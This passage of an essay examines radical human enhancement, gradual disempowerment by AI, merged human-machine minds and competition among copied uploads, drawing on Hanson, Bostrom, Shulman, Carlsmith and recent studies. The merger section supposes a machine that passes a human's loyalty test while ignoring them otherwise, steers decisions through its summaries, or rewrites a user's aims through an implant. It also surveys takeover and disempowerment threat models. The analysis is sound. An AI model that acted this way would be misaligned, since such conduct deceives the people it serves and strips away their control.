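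The most serious objection is that the stages add up to what Agar feared. Brennan considers the reply that our descendants would still care about us. If *Homo sapiens* had evolved from *Homo erectus* only 500 years ago, we would be more curious about *Homo erectus* than we are now, but Brennan admits that our interest would be mainly biological and that we would still look to our own species for our philosophy and culture. He accepts that enhanced people might become strangers to their ancestors. He thinks this would be acceptable for the sake of progress that humanity had chosen, and adds that people could stop if things went badly.

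But each generation would judge whether things were going badly by values that the earlier stages had already changed. Agar thinks we should judge radical enhancement by the values we have now. On Brennan's plan, every generation could approve of its own step while nobody approved of the whole change, because approval, like similarity, need not carry over from one end of a chain to the other.

A reviewer raised the heap of sand against Brennan too, asking how many moderate enhancements make a radical one. Brennan sensibly answers that we can recognise clear cases, such as living for 1,000 years, without knowing where the line is. He offers four signs that an enhancement is radical:

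- No unenhanced human could do what it allows.
- It raises serious questions about moral status.
- It greatly changes how vulnerable people are.
- It leaves the enhanced and the unenhanced unable to relate to each other.

These signs don't define radical enhancement. A vertical jump of ten feet is impossible for us, since the record Brennan cites is 5.4 feet, but it hardly seems radical. Brennan has shown how to make the transition less of a shock, but if we can recognise radical enhancement when we see it, we can recognise it at the end of his stages, and Agar's worries about the end result remain.

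### Whether our descendants would drift away anyway

Perhaps our descendants will be strangers to us whatever we do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI tells us little about what it will want once it is much more powerful, and that its goals will probably be incompatible with our survival. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that this reasoning would give us grounds to fear any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them", we can't predict what the bigger group will want either, so by the same logic we should expect it to kill us.

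Some people object to Hanson that AIs would change much faster than human descendants. He expects human culture to change quickly too, and doubts that clock time matters compared with how much the creatures involved experience. He seems right about clock time, since uploads running 300 times as fast as a brain could fit three centuries of argument and reconsideration into one year. But people living beside them at normal speed would have only that one year to adjust, so the change could still be brutally fast for them.

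The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already answered an earlier version of the challenge. In his reconstruction, Hanson thinks that competition, chance and economic growth have changed human values enormously, with reasoning playing little part, and that values will keep changing this way even without AI. Hanson also points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them.

Carlsmith points out that our being glad the Greeks didn't make us more Greek proves nothing. Nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and if we created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. The better test is whether the Greeks, after thinking it over, would be glad too. Aristotle defended slavery. If we could explain to him why it is wrong and he came to agree, then by his own standards he would have been mistaken to prevent its abolition,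 and that kind of change is growth. But if Hanson is right that reasoning had little to do with how values changed, and the Greeks would still be horrified after hearing us out, the example gives us a reason to take more control over the future rather than to welcome values that would horrify us in the same way.

Carlsmith is uneasy about that conclusion, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the danger in it. He doesn't want us to fix today's values forever, because that would block improvements we would come to accept. He also doesn't think that influencing which people will exist amounts to brainwashing them. He suspects Hanson of exaggerating how horrified the Greeks would be, and of assuming too easily that laws would still protect us once AIs held most of the power.

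Carlsmith's test is better than asking how long a change took, since a change produced by a thousand years of drift could fail it, while one produced by a single good conversation could pass. How to apply the test is less clear. If we taught Aristotle for fifty years, one reasonable step at a time, he might end up agreeing with almost anything, and he might no longer be the person whose approval we wanted.

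Some evidence also suggests that human values drift less freely than Hanson claims. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* reports Hanson's own view that farming made people more obedient, and that wealth has partly returned us to forager habits such as promiscuity and democracy. If so, some underlying human disposition survived thousands of years of pressure and reemerged when the pressure eased. Gene editing could remove that disposition. Hanson's most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, but that offers little reassurance if they are adapted to meet an employer's requirements.

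### Losing influence without choosing to

Hanson's critics mostly fear a sudden takeover by AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow one that involves no attack or malicious actor. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of modest improvements in AI.

The argument starts from the fact that these systems need us. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people some power even where they have no vote, because they can strike, leave or refuse to fight. If AIs did the work, funded the state and enforced its laws, a government could ignore its citizens without collapsing. Each company that replaced its staff and each ministry that handed a decision to software might have a good reason. Losing power in one area would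 also make people more likely to lose it in others, since those with economic power can influence politics and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they might struggle to get what they need to live. They also worry that AI could produce new ideas and habits faster than societies develop "antibodies" to the harmful ones. That makes the speed of the change relevant again, but only relative to how fast our defences develop.

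*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an early large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants, suggests how some of this might begin. It found people treating the AI as an authority and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, though the cause is uncertain. The study shows people giving up some of their judgement without anyone forcing them, but it is only weak evidence for the larger claim, because taking bad advice about a marriage is a long way from losing control of a government.

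Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the larger decline would go so smoothly. He objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, as if people would watch and do nothing. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to. People who expect AI to take over may organise, vote and fight long before it could.

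Jedlička's objection to the idea of an unopposed slide is strong, and history supports it. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, and a strike by workers the company no longer needs stops nothing. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's power comes from, a slow change gives us time to resist, but our resistance becomes less effective as the change proceeds. People would then do best to object early, when the losses are still small and objecting seems like an overreaction.

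In Slow Handover, raising children might become a little more expensive each decade and human work a little less useful, until people had fewer and fewer children without any generation deciding to be among the last. Humanity would not lose control in any particular year, so people who wanted to stop in time would have to compare their position with a fixed starting point instead of with the year before. They could agree, for example, that human officials must always be able to overrule the machines that run the courts and the police, or that people must receive at least half of all income. Any exact figure would be arbitrary, but without one people might never find a moment to object.

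## Whether a merged mind would keep a working human part

People could also gradually lose the power to overrule machines within a single merged mind. In Merger, the machine parts can improve every year while the brain stays much the same, so the brain would increasingly slow them down. Anyone in a hurry would have a reason to bypass it, first in small matters and later in large ones. A merger that went this way would end in replacement. The human part might remain alive and comfortable, but it would have no say in what the mind did.

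### How much a slow part slows the whole

Computer engineers have long had a formula for this problem. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less if the rest stays slow. Suppose a brain does a share h of some job at human speed, and a machine does the rest s times as fast as the brain could. If the brain alone would take one day, the merged mind takes h days for the human share and (1 − h)/s days for the machine's share. So:

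speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

When h is 0.1, a machine part 100 times as fast as the brain makes the whole mind only about 9 times as fast. Even a machine part that took no time would make it only 10 times as fast, because the brain's share of the work would still take a tenth of a day.

| Share of the work at human speed | Machine 10 times as fast | Machine 100 times as fast | Machine 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
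|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

As the machine gets faster, keeping the brain involved puts the merged mind further behind a rival who gives the whole job to the same machine. The rival would work hs + 1 − h times as fast as the merged mind. With h at 0.1, that is about twice as fast when s is 10 and about 100 times as fast when s is 1,000.

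The formula assumes that the brain and the machine take turns on a job of fixed size. A merged mind could partly avoid these constraints. The machine could prepare for each answer the brain might give, or the two could take on bigger jobs. A brain that used to spend an hour directing nine hours of machine work might spend the same hour directing nine thousand. The delay would then matter less, but the brain would have to direct a thousand times as much work in that hour, so it would direct most of it only vaguely.

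The formula also leaves out the quality of decisions. An hour's delay matters little if it prevents a disastrous mistake, so a slow brain could still be worth waiting for if it noticed things the machine missed.

### Ten bits per second

Elon Musk, who hopes implants will let people keep up with AI, thinks the slow part is our fingers. If he is right, a good enough implant would speed up the human part of a merged mind and solve much of the problem. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in January 2025, that the slow part is thought itself. They estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

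They get this figure by asking how many different outcomes a person could have chosen between in a given time. An expert typist hits about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

The best evidence that finger speed doesn't explain the limit comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, because they study the cube before they start turning it. In one record attempt, the player took in one of 43 billion billion possible arrangements in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Taking in the cube was about as slow as turning it. Other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is a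 rough figure. But our senses collect about a billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times as much, so a factor of five makes little difference to the comparison. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained this gap.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even through an implant, so he could just use a telephone. It also describes hypothetical machines that think at thousands of bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a machine would process as many bits in ten minutes as a person does in sixteen waking hours.

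Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expects more electrodes to reduce errors and bypass damaged nerves, but thinks the gains will shrink once the limit is how quickly people form their next aim. The paper leaves open whether the brain can form plans faster than the body can carry them out, since all the existing measurements come from people using their bodies normally.

Jiang also describes how a wide interface could bypass its user. An implant might detect a word that someone is about to say and then decides not to, or a movement that they prepare and then cancel. Jiang counts such signals as the person's own expression only once the person has selected and confirmed them. More electrodes would pick up more signals that needed confirming. An interface that skipped this step would be faster, but partly because it would treat unconfirmed signals as the person's decisions.

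### The implant makers' reply

Companies that make implants have a commercial interest in disputing the figure of 10 bits per second. Angle replies for one of them, Paradromics, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He supposes that each of 14 groups of joints, such as the shoulders and knees, can be in ten positions and is recorded ten times a second. Describing a person's posture would then take about 465 bits per second. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* goes further and argues that people could not manage everyday activities if their brains worked at only 10 bits per second.

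This doesn't refute Zheng and Meister, who count only the differences that matter to a task. The figure of 465 bits would be right if people chose each joint's position separately and at random, but someone walking to the shops doesn't choose the angle of each knee. Practised movements, reflexes and the shape of the body largely determine those angles.

Angle makes a better point that doesn't depend on the figure. He accepts that people make decisions slowly, but says experience involves much more than decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which you throw a basketball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw the ball, but would miss most of the fun.

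That is a good reason to build implants that do more than carry commands, and perhaps to keep the brain in a merged mind. But it only supports keeping the brain to enjoy the game, not to decide where to throw. Angle says people want to drive and not be passengers, and a merged person could have rich experiences and still become a passenger.

### Consent that only a brain can give

A merged person might be willing to let the machine do most of the work if they had agreed to it. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues that their ability to consent is also limited. His model assumes that a person's own brain must do any processing that directly determines whether their consent is valid. A machine can help, but the brain can exchange information with it only as fast as the brain can process that information.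 If Φ is the brain's capacity, the most consent a person can give is g(Φ, Φ), where g rises with both the brain's own processing and the flow of information to and from the machine. A better machine doesn't raise this limit. In the model, AI improves exponentially, so it eventually overtakes anyone who relies on machine parts alone.

Kitamura's solution is to enlarge the brain with organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. More tissue would raise the limit on consent, but he assumes it would also increase the risk to the person's identity. He therefore prefers to combine tissue with machines, which needs less tissue for the same total capacity. Even so, the person has to continue adding tissue to keep up with AI, so the risk still grows.

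Much of this follows directly from the assumptions. Anyone who thinks machine parts can become part of a person will ask why newly grown tissue can consent for that person when a chip they have lived with for thirty years can't. The model also suggests that consent must be continuous. A patient can agree to an operation without following every cut, because other doctors would notice if the surgeon did something outrageous. A merged person could likewise agree to a general plan, but would need someone or something to notice if anything outrageous was done in carrying it out.

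### What happened to people in chess

Chess players were among the first people to work with machines that could beat them. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Freestyle events followed, in which teams could use any help they liked. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won one against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a computer could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

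That result shows that the amateurs could beat stronger players who also had computers, but not whether people improved on the computers themselves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tested this in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* by comparing 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone. He judged every move with Stockfish 4, a stronger program released in 2013. The teams chose Stockfish's preferred move more often than the computers did and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but their errors were slightly larger on average.

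So the human advantage was already doubtful by 2008. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the humans, because many of the computers' games allowed more time per move. Regan also compared the quality of moves, not the results of games between teams and computers.

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to use computers. It describes the game as combining the "strategy and planning of humans guided by the accuracy of machines". If human planning still mattered, we might expect the best planners to win outright. Andrey Kochemasov did so in the world championship final that ended in 2019, as did Jon Edwards in one that ended in 2022. But three players shared the title in another final that ended that year, and ten shared it in the final that ended in 2025.

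A ten-way tie suggests that it now makes little difference who is using the computer. It doesn't rule out a small human contribution, because good play by both sides usually leads to a draw, and a small contribution might not change that result.

The blogger Scott Alexander is more confident. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he writes that for about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, a human and a chess program together could beat a program alone, but that now "the human no longer adds anything". He thinks there might be a similar period when a person joined to an AI could outperform either alone, but that it will end long before the technology to join them exists. He adds that a few eccentric rich people might merge anyway, which would leave them slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else.

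Alexander has other reasons to doubt that people will merge with AI by default. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants one. A calculator in your head would not be much better than one in your hand, and a true merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might not be clear in what sense it was still yours. The sword is a poor comparison, since people do accept implants that restore hearing or steady a heartbeat. His point about timing is much harder to answer. If AI has to become very advanced before merger is possible, the brain may have little left to contribute by then.

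### Three phases

In 2023 Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar described a more general pattern, which they called cyborg periods. In an activity's human phase, people do better than machines, and machines add little. In the cyborg phase, people and machines together do better than either alone. In the AI phase, machines do as well alone as with human help. Activities can go through these phases at different times, so chess might reach the AI phase while people still make a difference in diplomacy.

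It is hard to tell when the mixed phase ends. Some people say chess reached the AI phase long ago, because more computing power could make up for losing the human. Others question whether there is evidence that people add nothing. A good experiment would compare the same program with and without a person, using the same hardware and amount of time, over thousands of games from positions that don't easily lead to draws.

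If the pattern holds, the machine parts of a merged mind would take over some kinds of thinking sooner than others. They might take over a merged lawyer's legal research in the first year, while her brain might still be choosing which clients to trust twenty years later. Alexander's argument works only if people have lost their advantage in everything that matters by the time merger is possible, and chess alone can't show that.

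### Whether people improve on AI elsewhere

Outside chess, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments comparing human-AI teams with people and AI working alone. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The numbers are out of date, because the experiments are from 2020 to mid-2023 and most of the systems were far weaker than today's. The pattern is still a bad sign for merger, because it suggests that people lower a team's performance once the machine is better than they are.

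One reason may be that people don't know when to defer to the AI. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The doctors who could use GPT-4, an early AI model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had the better answer available and often didn't use it. Joining the AI to their brains might remove that problem, but perhaps by making it harder for them to disagree with it.

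By late 2026, AI could do much of the work in some difficult fields. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a decades-old problem about the quickest way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying the result. In such a partnership, people mostly make sure that others can understand and trust the AI's results.

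Research also involves judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and people may still be better at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

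The test measures agreement with researchers, so it can't show whether the researchers are right. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. *IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids the first problem. It compares AI proposals with research that people later published, and choosing differently from people doesn't necessarily count against the AI. But experts who judged the ideas without knowing their source found the AI's unusual proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than people's unusual papers. The papers had an advantage, though, because their ideas had already worked well enough to be published.

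People are already losing their lead in a related skill, designing experiments for a given problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight tasks from advanced AI research. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. At least two experts attempted each task, and Sherburn compared each model with the best of their attempts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the experts with less than half as much computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The size of its lead is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency.

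These results suggest that the human part of a merged researcher would be most useful in deciding what to study and of little use in deciding how to study it. Baig and colleagues think future models could eliminate even that advantage, and their best model already agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on proposals that answered different questions.

### Aims instead of speed

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that the human part could supply aims and leave the work that needs speed to the machine. The rules of chess fix the aim, so a person can contribute only by finding better moves, but in most of life someone has to decide what to want. This can take very little time. A juror's verdict is one bit of information, and a father who says "find a cure for my daughter" may give a machine years of work in two seconds. In a real example, people had wanted a solution to Khanna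 and his colleagues' problem for decades before an AI found one.

Musk's comparison with the cortex and the limbic system suggests how this could work. The limbic system influences much of what we do, even though the cortex is far better at planning. If the machine served the brain as the cortex serves the limbic system, h could be tiny and the human part would still decide what goals the whole mind pursued.

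But a part that must approve every decision can still have no influence in practice. Every Act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. Britain has kept this requirement partly because it hardly slows anything down, and a merged mind might keep requiring the brain's approval for the same reason.

The juror's one-bit verdict is worth having because the juror has heard weeks of evidence. A merged person would have to learn about the machine's work at about 10 bits per second, so they would depend on summaries, which the machine would probably write. Whoever writes the summaries has great influence over the verdict. The person could have a machine from another maker check them, and could examine a few randomly chosen decisions in full each month. These checks would be slow, and competitors who skipped them would get ahead, so people might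 need a law requiring everyone to do them.

The aims also have to come from the person. An implant that can write to the brain could make someone want whatever was easiest to provide, and then provide it. The person would be satisfied and never object. Friends without implants might notice the change, and so might the person, if he or she had written down beforehand what mattered to them. But people should also be able to change their aims for good reasons, and comparing their aims with an old list wouldn't show whether they had changed their minds or been manipulated.

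The brain could also lose its role in a more innocent way. If the machine learned to predict the person's decisions correctly 999 times in 1,000, consulting the brain would seem a waste of time, and the machine might stop doing it. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern of memories and intentions may not mind. On that view, a machine that carries the same aims and revises them as the person would have has become part of the person, and dropping the brain may be the last step of a transformation. But a machine that learned what someone wanted at forty might not revise those aims as the person would have by sixty, and nobody would find out once it had stopped consulting the brain.

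A person could check whether the human part still works by refusing something the machine expects them to approve. If the merged mind changes course, the brain's aims still count. If it finds reasons to wait, or the person soon comes to believe they agreed with the plan all along, their approval may already be a formality. A machine that recognised the test could pass it and ignore the brain the rest of the time, so some of the refusals would have to be about things that mattered, while the person could still bear the consequences.

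## Whether competition among copied minds would remove human traits

Each merged mind includes a brain that takes twenty years to mature, which limits how fast merged minds can multiply. Uploads could copy themselves in minutes. If one upload did slightly more work for the same money, it might soon have a million copies. Traits that slowed the others down, such as a habit of singing or a wish to see their children, would then become rare without anyone deciding to remove them.

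### Hanson's model

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed account of an economy of uploads, which he calls "ems". Once an upload can do a job, anyone with spare hardware can copy it along with its training. Suppose an accountant's upload earns $50 an hour and the computer that runs it costs $1 an hour to rent. Each extra copy makes a profit of $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until the supply of accountants pushes their wage down to nearly $1. The same happens in other jobs, and biological humans lose their work because they can't live on $1 an hour.

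This is the process that Thomas Malthus described in 1798, in which population grows faster than output and wages fall to near subsistence. It stopped describing industrial countries long ago, because their economies grew faster than their populations. With uploads, population would again grow faster than the economy. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson says the model also assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves and that they don't band together to keep wages up. But only a few would need to be willing. If 999 good accountants refused to copy themselves and one agreed, copies of that one could fill every vacancy.

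Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running a mind by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks a clan might have billions or trillions of members. Skill would no longer earn much extra, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as an average janitor. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

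The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. In Hanson's baseline, it doubles every month or faster, and at a monthly rate it would be about 17 million times bigger in two years. He bases this on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and on how much growth sped up when people took up farming and then industry. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), calls monthly doubling an extraordinary claim that lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. His criticism seems fair, since two past accelerations are weak evidence for a third. The argument about wages could still hold with slower growth, because it requires only that uploads can multiply faster than the economy grows.

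A more serious problem is Hanson's assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. By late 2026, AI was supplying the main ideas for new algorithms, while the largest nervous system mapped completely was a fruit fly's. If AI reaches human ability before uploads arrive, uploads will have to compete with minds that never had human traits.

### Why Hanson thinks they would still be human

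Most of Hanson's uploads live in a few dense cities of computer hardware and experience a virtual world. They typically run at 1,000 times human speed and work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. They are poor, earning little more than it costs to run them, but they need not feel hunger, pain or exhaustion, and their surroundings are beautiful. After a few centuries of experience, their minds become too inflexible to compete, and they retire to slower, cheaper hardware.

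In Hanson's scenario, short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An upload makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires at the end of it. He thinks uploads would regard a spur that ends as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, much as some people regard an evening they were too drunk to recall. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would experience it as 1,000 to 2,000 years.

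Hanson expects uploads to remain recognisably human because brains are too complicated to redesign. Engineers could make small adjustments, but they would not know how to remove a major ability without ruining the rest. Uploads might have less interest in art, sex or raising children, but they would still fall in love, tell stories, swear at work and worry about status. Hanson thinks the features that support social life, and those we share with most mammals, would last longest. He also expects uploads to be unusually clever and conscientious, and more likely to be married and religious, because he thinks selection would favour productive people.

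Caplan, also writing for Econlib, asks why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, who have little personal life and serve without complaint. That would change the picture of daily life, but such people are still human, even if they are a very narrow selection of humanity. The larger worry is what happens in later periods. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) considers the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence one of the most uncertain assumptions in Hanson's book, and notes that Hanson leaves aside later and stranger eras. If the complexity of minds is what protects human traits, those traits are safe only until somebody understands minds well enough to separate their parts.

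### The arithmetic of selection

A small advantage is enough to remove a trait if it lasts. Suppose half of all uploads like to play and the other half only work, and each round of copying raises the ratio of workers to players by 1%. After n rounds there are 1.01ⁿ workers for every player. The table shows what this would mean if the total number of uploads stayed at a trillion.

| Rounds of copying | Workers for each player | Players left |
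|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 270 billion |
| 500 | 145 | 6.9 billion |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 48 million |
| 2,000 | 440 million | 2,300 |
| 3,000 | 9 trillion | Probably none |

A thousand rounds would take 83 years at one a month, or less than three years at one a day. Starting with very few workers would hardly help. Even if only one upload in a million were a worker, the workers would equal the players in number after about 1,400 rounds.

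In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues reported a similar result in a test tube. They copied a virus's genetic material over and over, keeping whatever copied itself fastest. Because they supplied the enzyme that does the copying, the virus no longer needed the genes it used to infect bacteria. After 74 transfers to fresh tubes, it had lost 83% of its genetic material. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala 2012) uses these "Spiegelman's monsters" as a warning about AI, because AIs that don't have to respect human life and property might similarly outcompete those that do.

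The experiment also illustrates that selection removes only traits that an environment makes useless. The arithmetic depends on play always being a 1% disadvantage and never bringing any benefit. If players were better at some jobs, they might become more valuable as they became rarer, and their numbers would stop falling.

### Bostrom's darker continuation

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines that people learn to take minds apart and connect pieces of one upload to pieces of another. An upload could then rent the best arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic itself, and might later hand over language and then its personal decisions. Uploads who preferred to do their own thinking would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and they would gradually lose to cheaper rivals. The result might be a rich and brilliant civilisation made of specialised modules, with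 nobody in it who felt anything. Bostrom objects to such a world because no one would be there to benefit from it, not because it would run on silicon.

In another of his scenarios, the workers remain conscious but have nothing left to enjoy except work. Humour, dancing, friendship and sport helped our ancestors survive and have children, but they may not help an upload get copied. The most successful uploads might spend all their time improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

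Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that uploads would keep play and art as ways to display their abilities, as a speaker shows cleverness through wit or a peacock shows fitness by carrying a large tail. Much display in nature is for attracting mates, and uploads reproduce without mates. Uploads could also pay an auditor to inspect their minds directly, which would reduce the need for display. And even if extravagant display survived, it might not be worth having. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, for example, chiefs competed by destroying huge amounts of wealth in public.

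The workers need not be miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against asking whether *we* would be happy working constantly and never seeing the people we love, because the uploads might feel differently. Hanson thinks productive people tend to be happier. A world of contented workers would be much better than one of suffering workers, but it would still have lost most of what Bostrom values.

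Bostrom says only that this could happen, and he is right that nothing in evolution rules it out. It is much less certain that consciousness itself would disappear. Selection could remove it only if minds without it can do the same work with fewer resources. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (Carlsmith, 2025), Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that any mind sophisticated enough to understand itself and the world is conscious to some degree. If so, even intense competition would leave conscious beings, though they might not be happy.

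### Copies that accept deletion

Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour groups of copies whose members are willing to die for the group. He calls these groups superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies. This change would not require a new kind of mind.

A superorganism's main advantage is that it can copy and delete its members freely. People work much better when they are rested and alert than they do on average. A superorganism could save a worker's mind at its best moment, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach the same lesson to a million copies in different ways, keep the copy that learned most and delete the rest. Individuals who wanted to go on living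 would object to these practices, so their employers would fall behind.

Deletion would also keep the group loyal. Copies that live for years in different places may come to want different things, but a copy that lasts only a day has little time for its goals to change. In Shulman's example of a war, one side can destroy the other by striking first, but will lose 90% of its own population when the other side retaliates. Ordinary people would see that loss as a catastrophe, but for a superorganism it might be no worse than the deletions of a normal working day.

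Some people already hold beliefs that would make them willing to be deleted. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds a copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive, and slightly fewer thought you would die. Anyone who regards a copy made last night as themselves may regard deletion today as losing a day's memories. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do. Copying could start with only a few such people.

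Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people share values closely in small teams but much less in large nations, because it is hard to keep large groups in agreement. If a superorganism continually replaces its workers with copies of one mind, it also loses what those workers learn. The mind that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist in that job. Hanson thinks property and contracts would achieve most of the same gains. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for itself, and the copy would remember having agreed.

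This is a good argument against giant superorganisms, but it is less reassuring about human traits. Hanson admits that his contracts would also favour people who accept such terms peacefully, though he expects weaker selection than Shulman does. In both scenarios, the wish to stay alive, one of the oldest and most widespread animal traits, becomes a disadvantage for most copies.

### Competing now and enjoying life later

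Shulman also offered one of the best reasons for hope, in a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagines two civilisations racing to settle the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts and start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Their probes must carry instructions for what to do afterwards, but Shulman suggests that this small extra load might slow a probe by a trillionth, leaving it about a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

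The plan works only if the race ends, because in an endless race even a tiny delay would eventually be decisive. Shulman thinks it would end, since the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. The probes must also copy their instructions without errors, which computers can do far better than living cells, and the Eudaimonians must be able to defend what they have claimed. Hanson commented that they would also need a lot of foresight and self-control.

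Carlsmith also points out that someone who wants resources in order to use them will hesitate to burn a galaxy for a slight gain in speed, but a Locust will not. Two patient rivals could agree to stop wasting galaxies, since both would gain. A Locust has no reason to agree, because burning resources to grow faster is what it wants. People with good values might also refuse to lie, or might have fragile humans to protect, and either could make them lose the race.

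The plan suits probes better than uploads. A probe can carry its makers' values as a few written instructions, but a person's liking for dancing isn't stored separately from the rest of their mind. Hanson made this objection to Shulman's superorganisms, saying that we may not be able to separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. An upload who gave up dancing for 1,000 years in order to win might no longer want to dance. As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests giving a copy of yourself, made before any changes, the power to reverse them if it thinks they have made you worse. But the copy would need to be able to enforce its decision on a self that had become richer and more capable.

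### Limiting copying by law

Suppose a government guaranteed every upload a minimum income but let uploads copy themselves freely. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be a billion claimants after a month. Bostrom notes that even settling space at the speed of light would not help, because the resources within reach would grow far more slowly than the population. Any income guarantee for uploads would therefore need a limit on copying.

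Bostrom doubts that we could keep ruthless minds from arising, because some people alive today would happily upload, make many copies and give up their leisure. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep a full range of human interests, so that having those interests pays. The less human minds could still do useful work, as long as they didn't displace the others.

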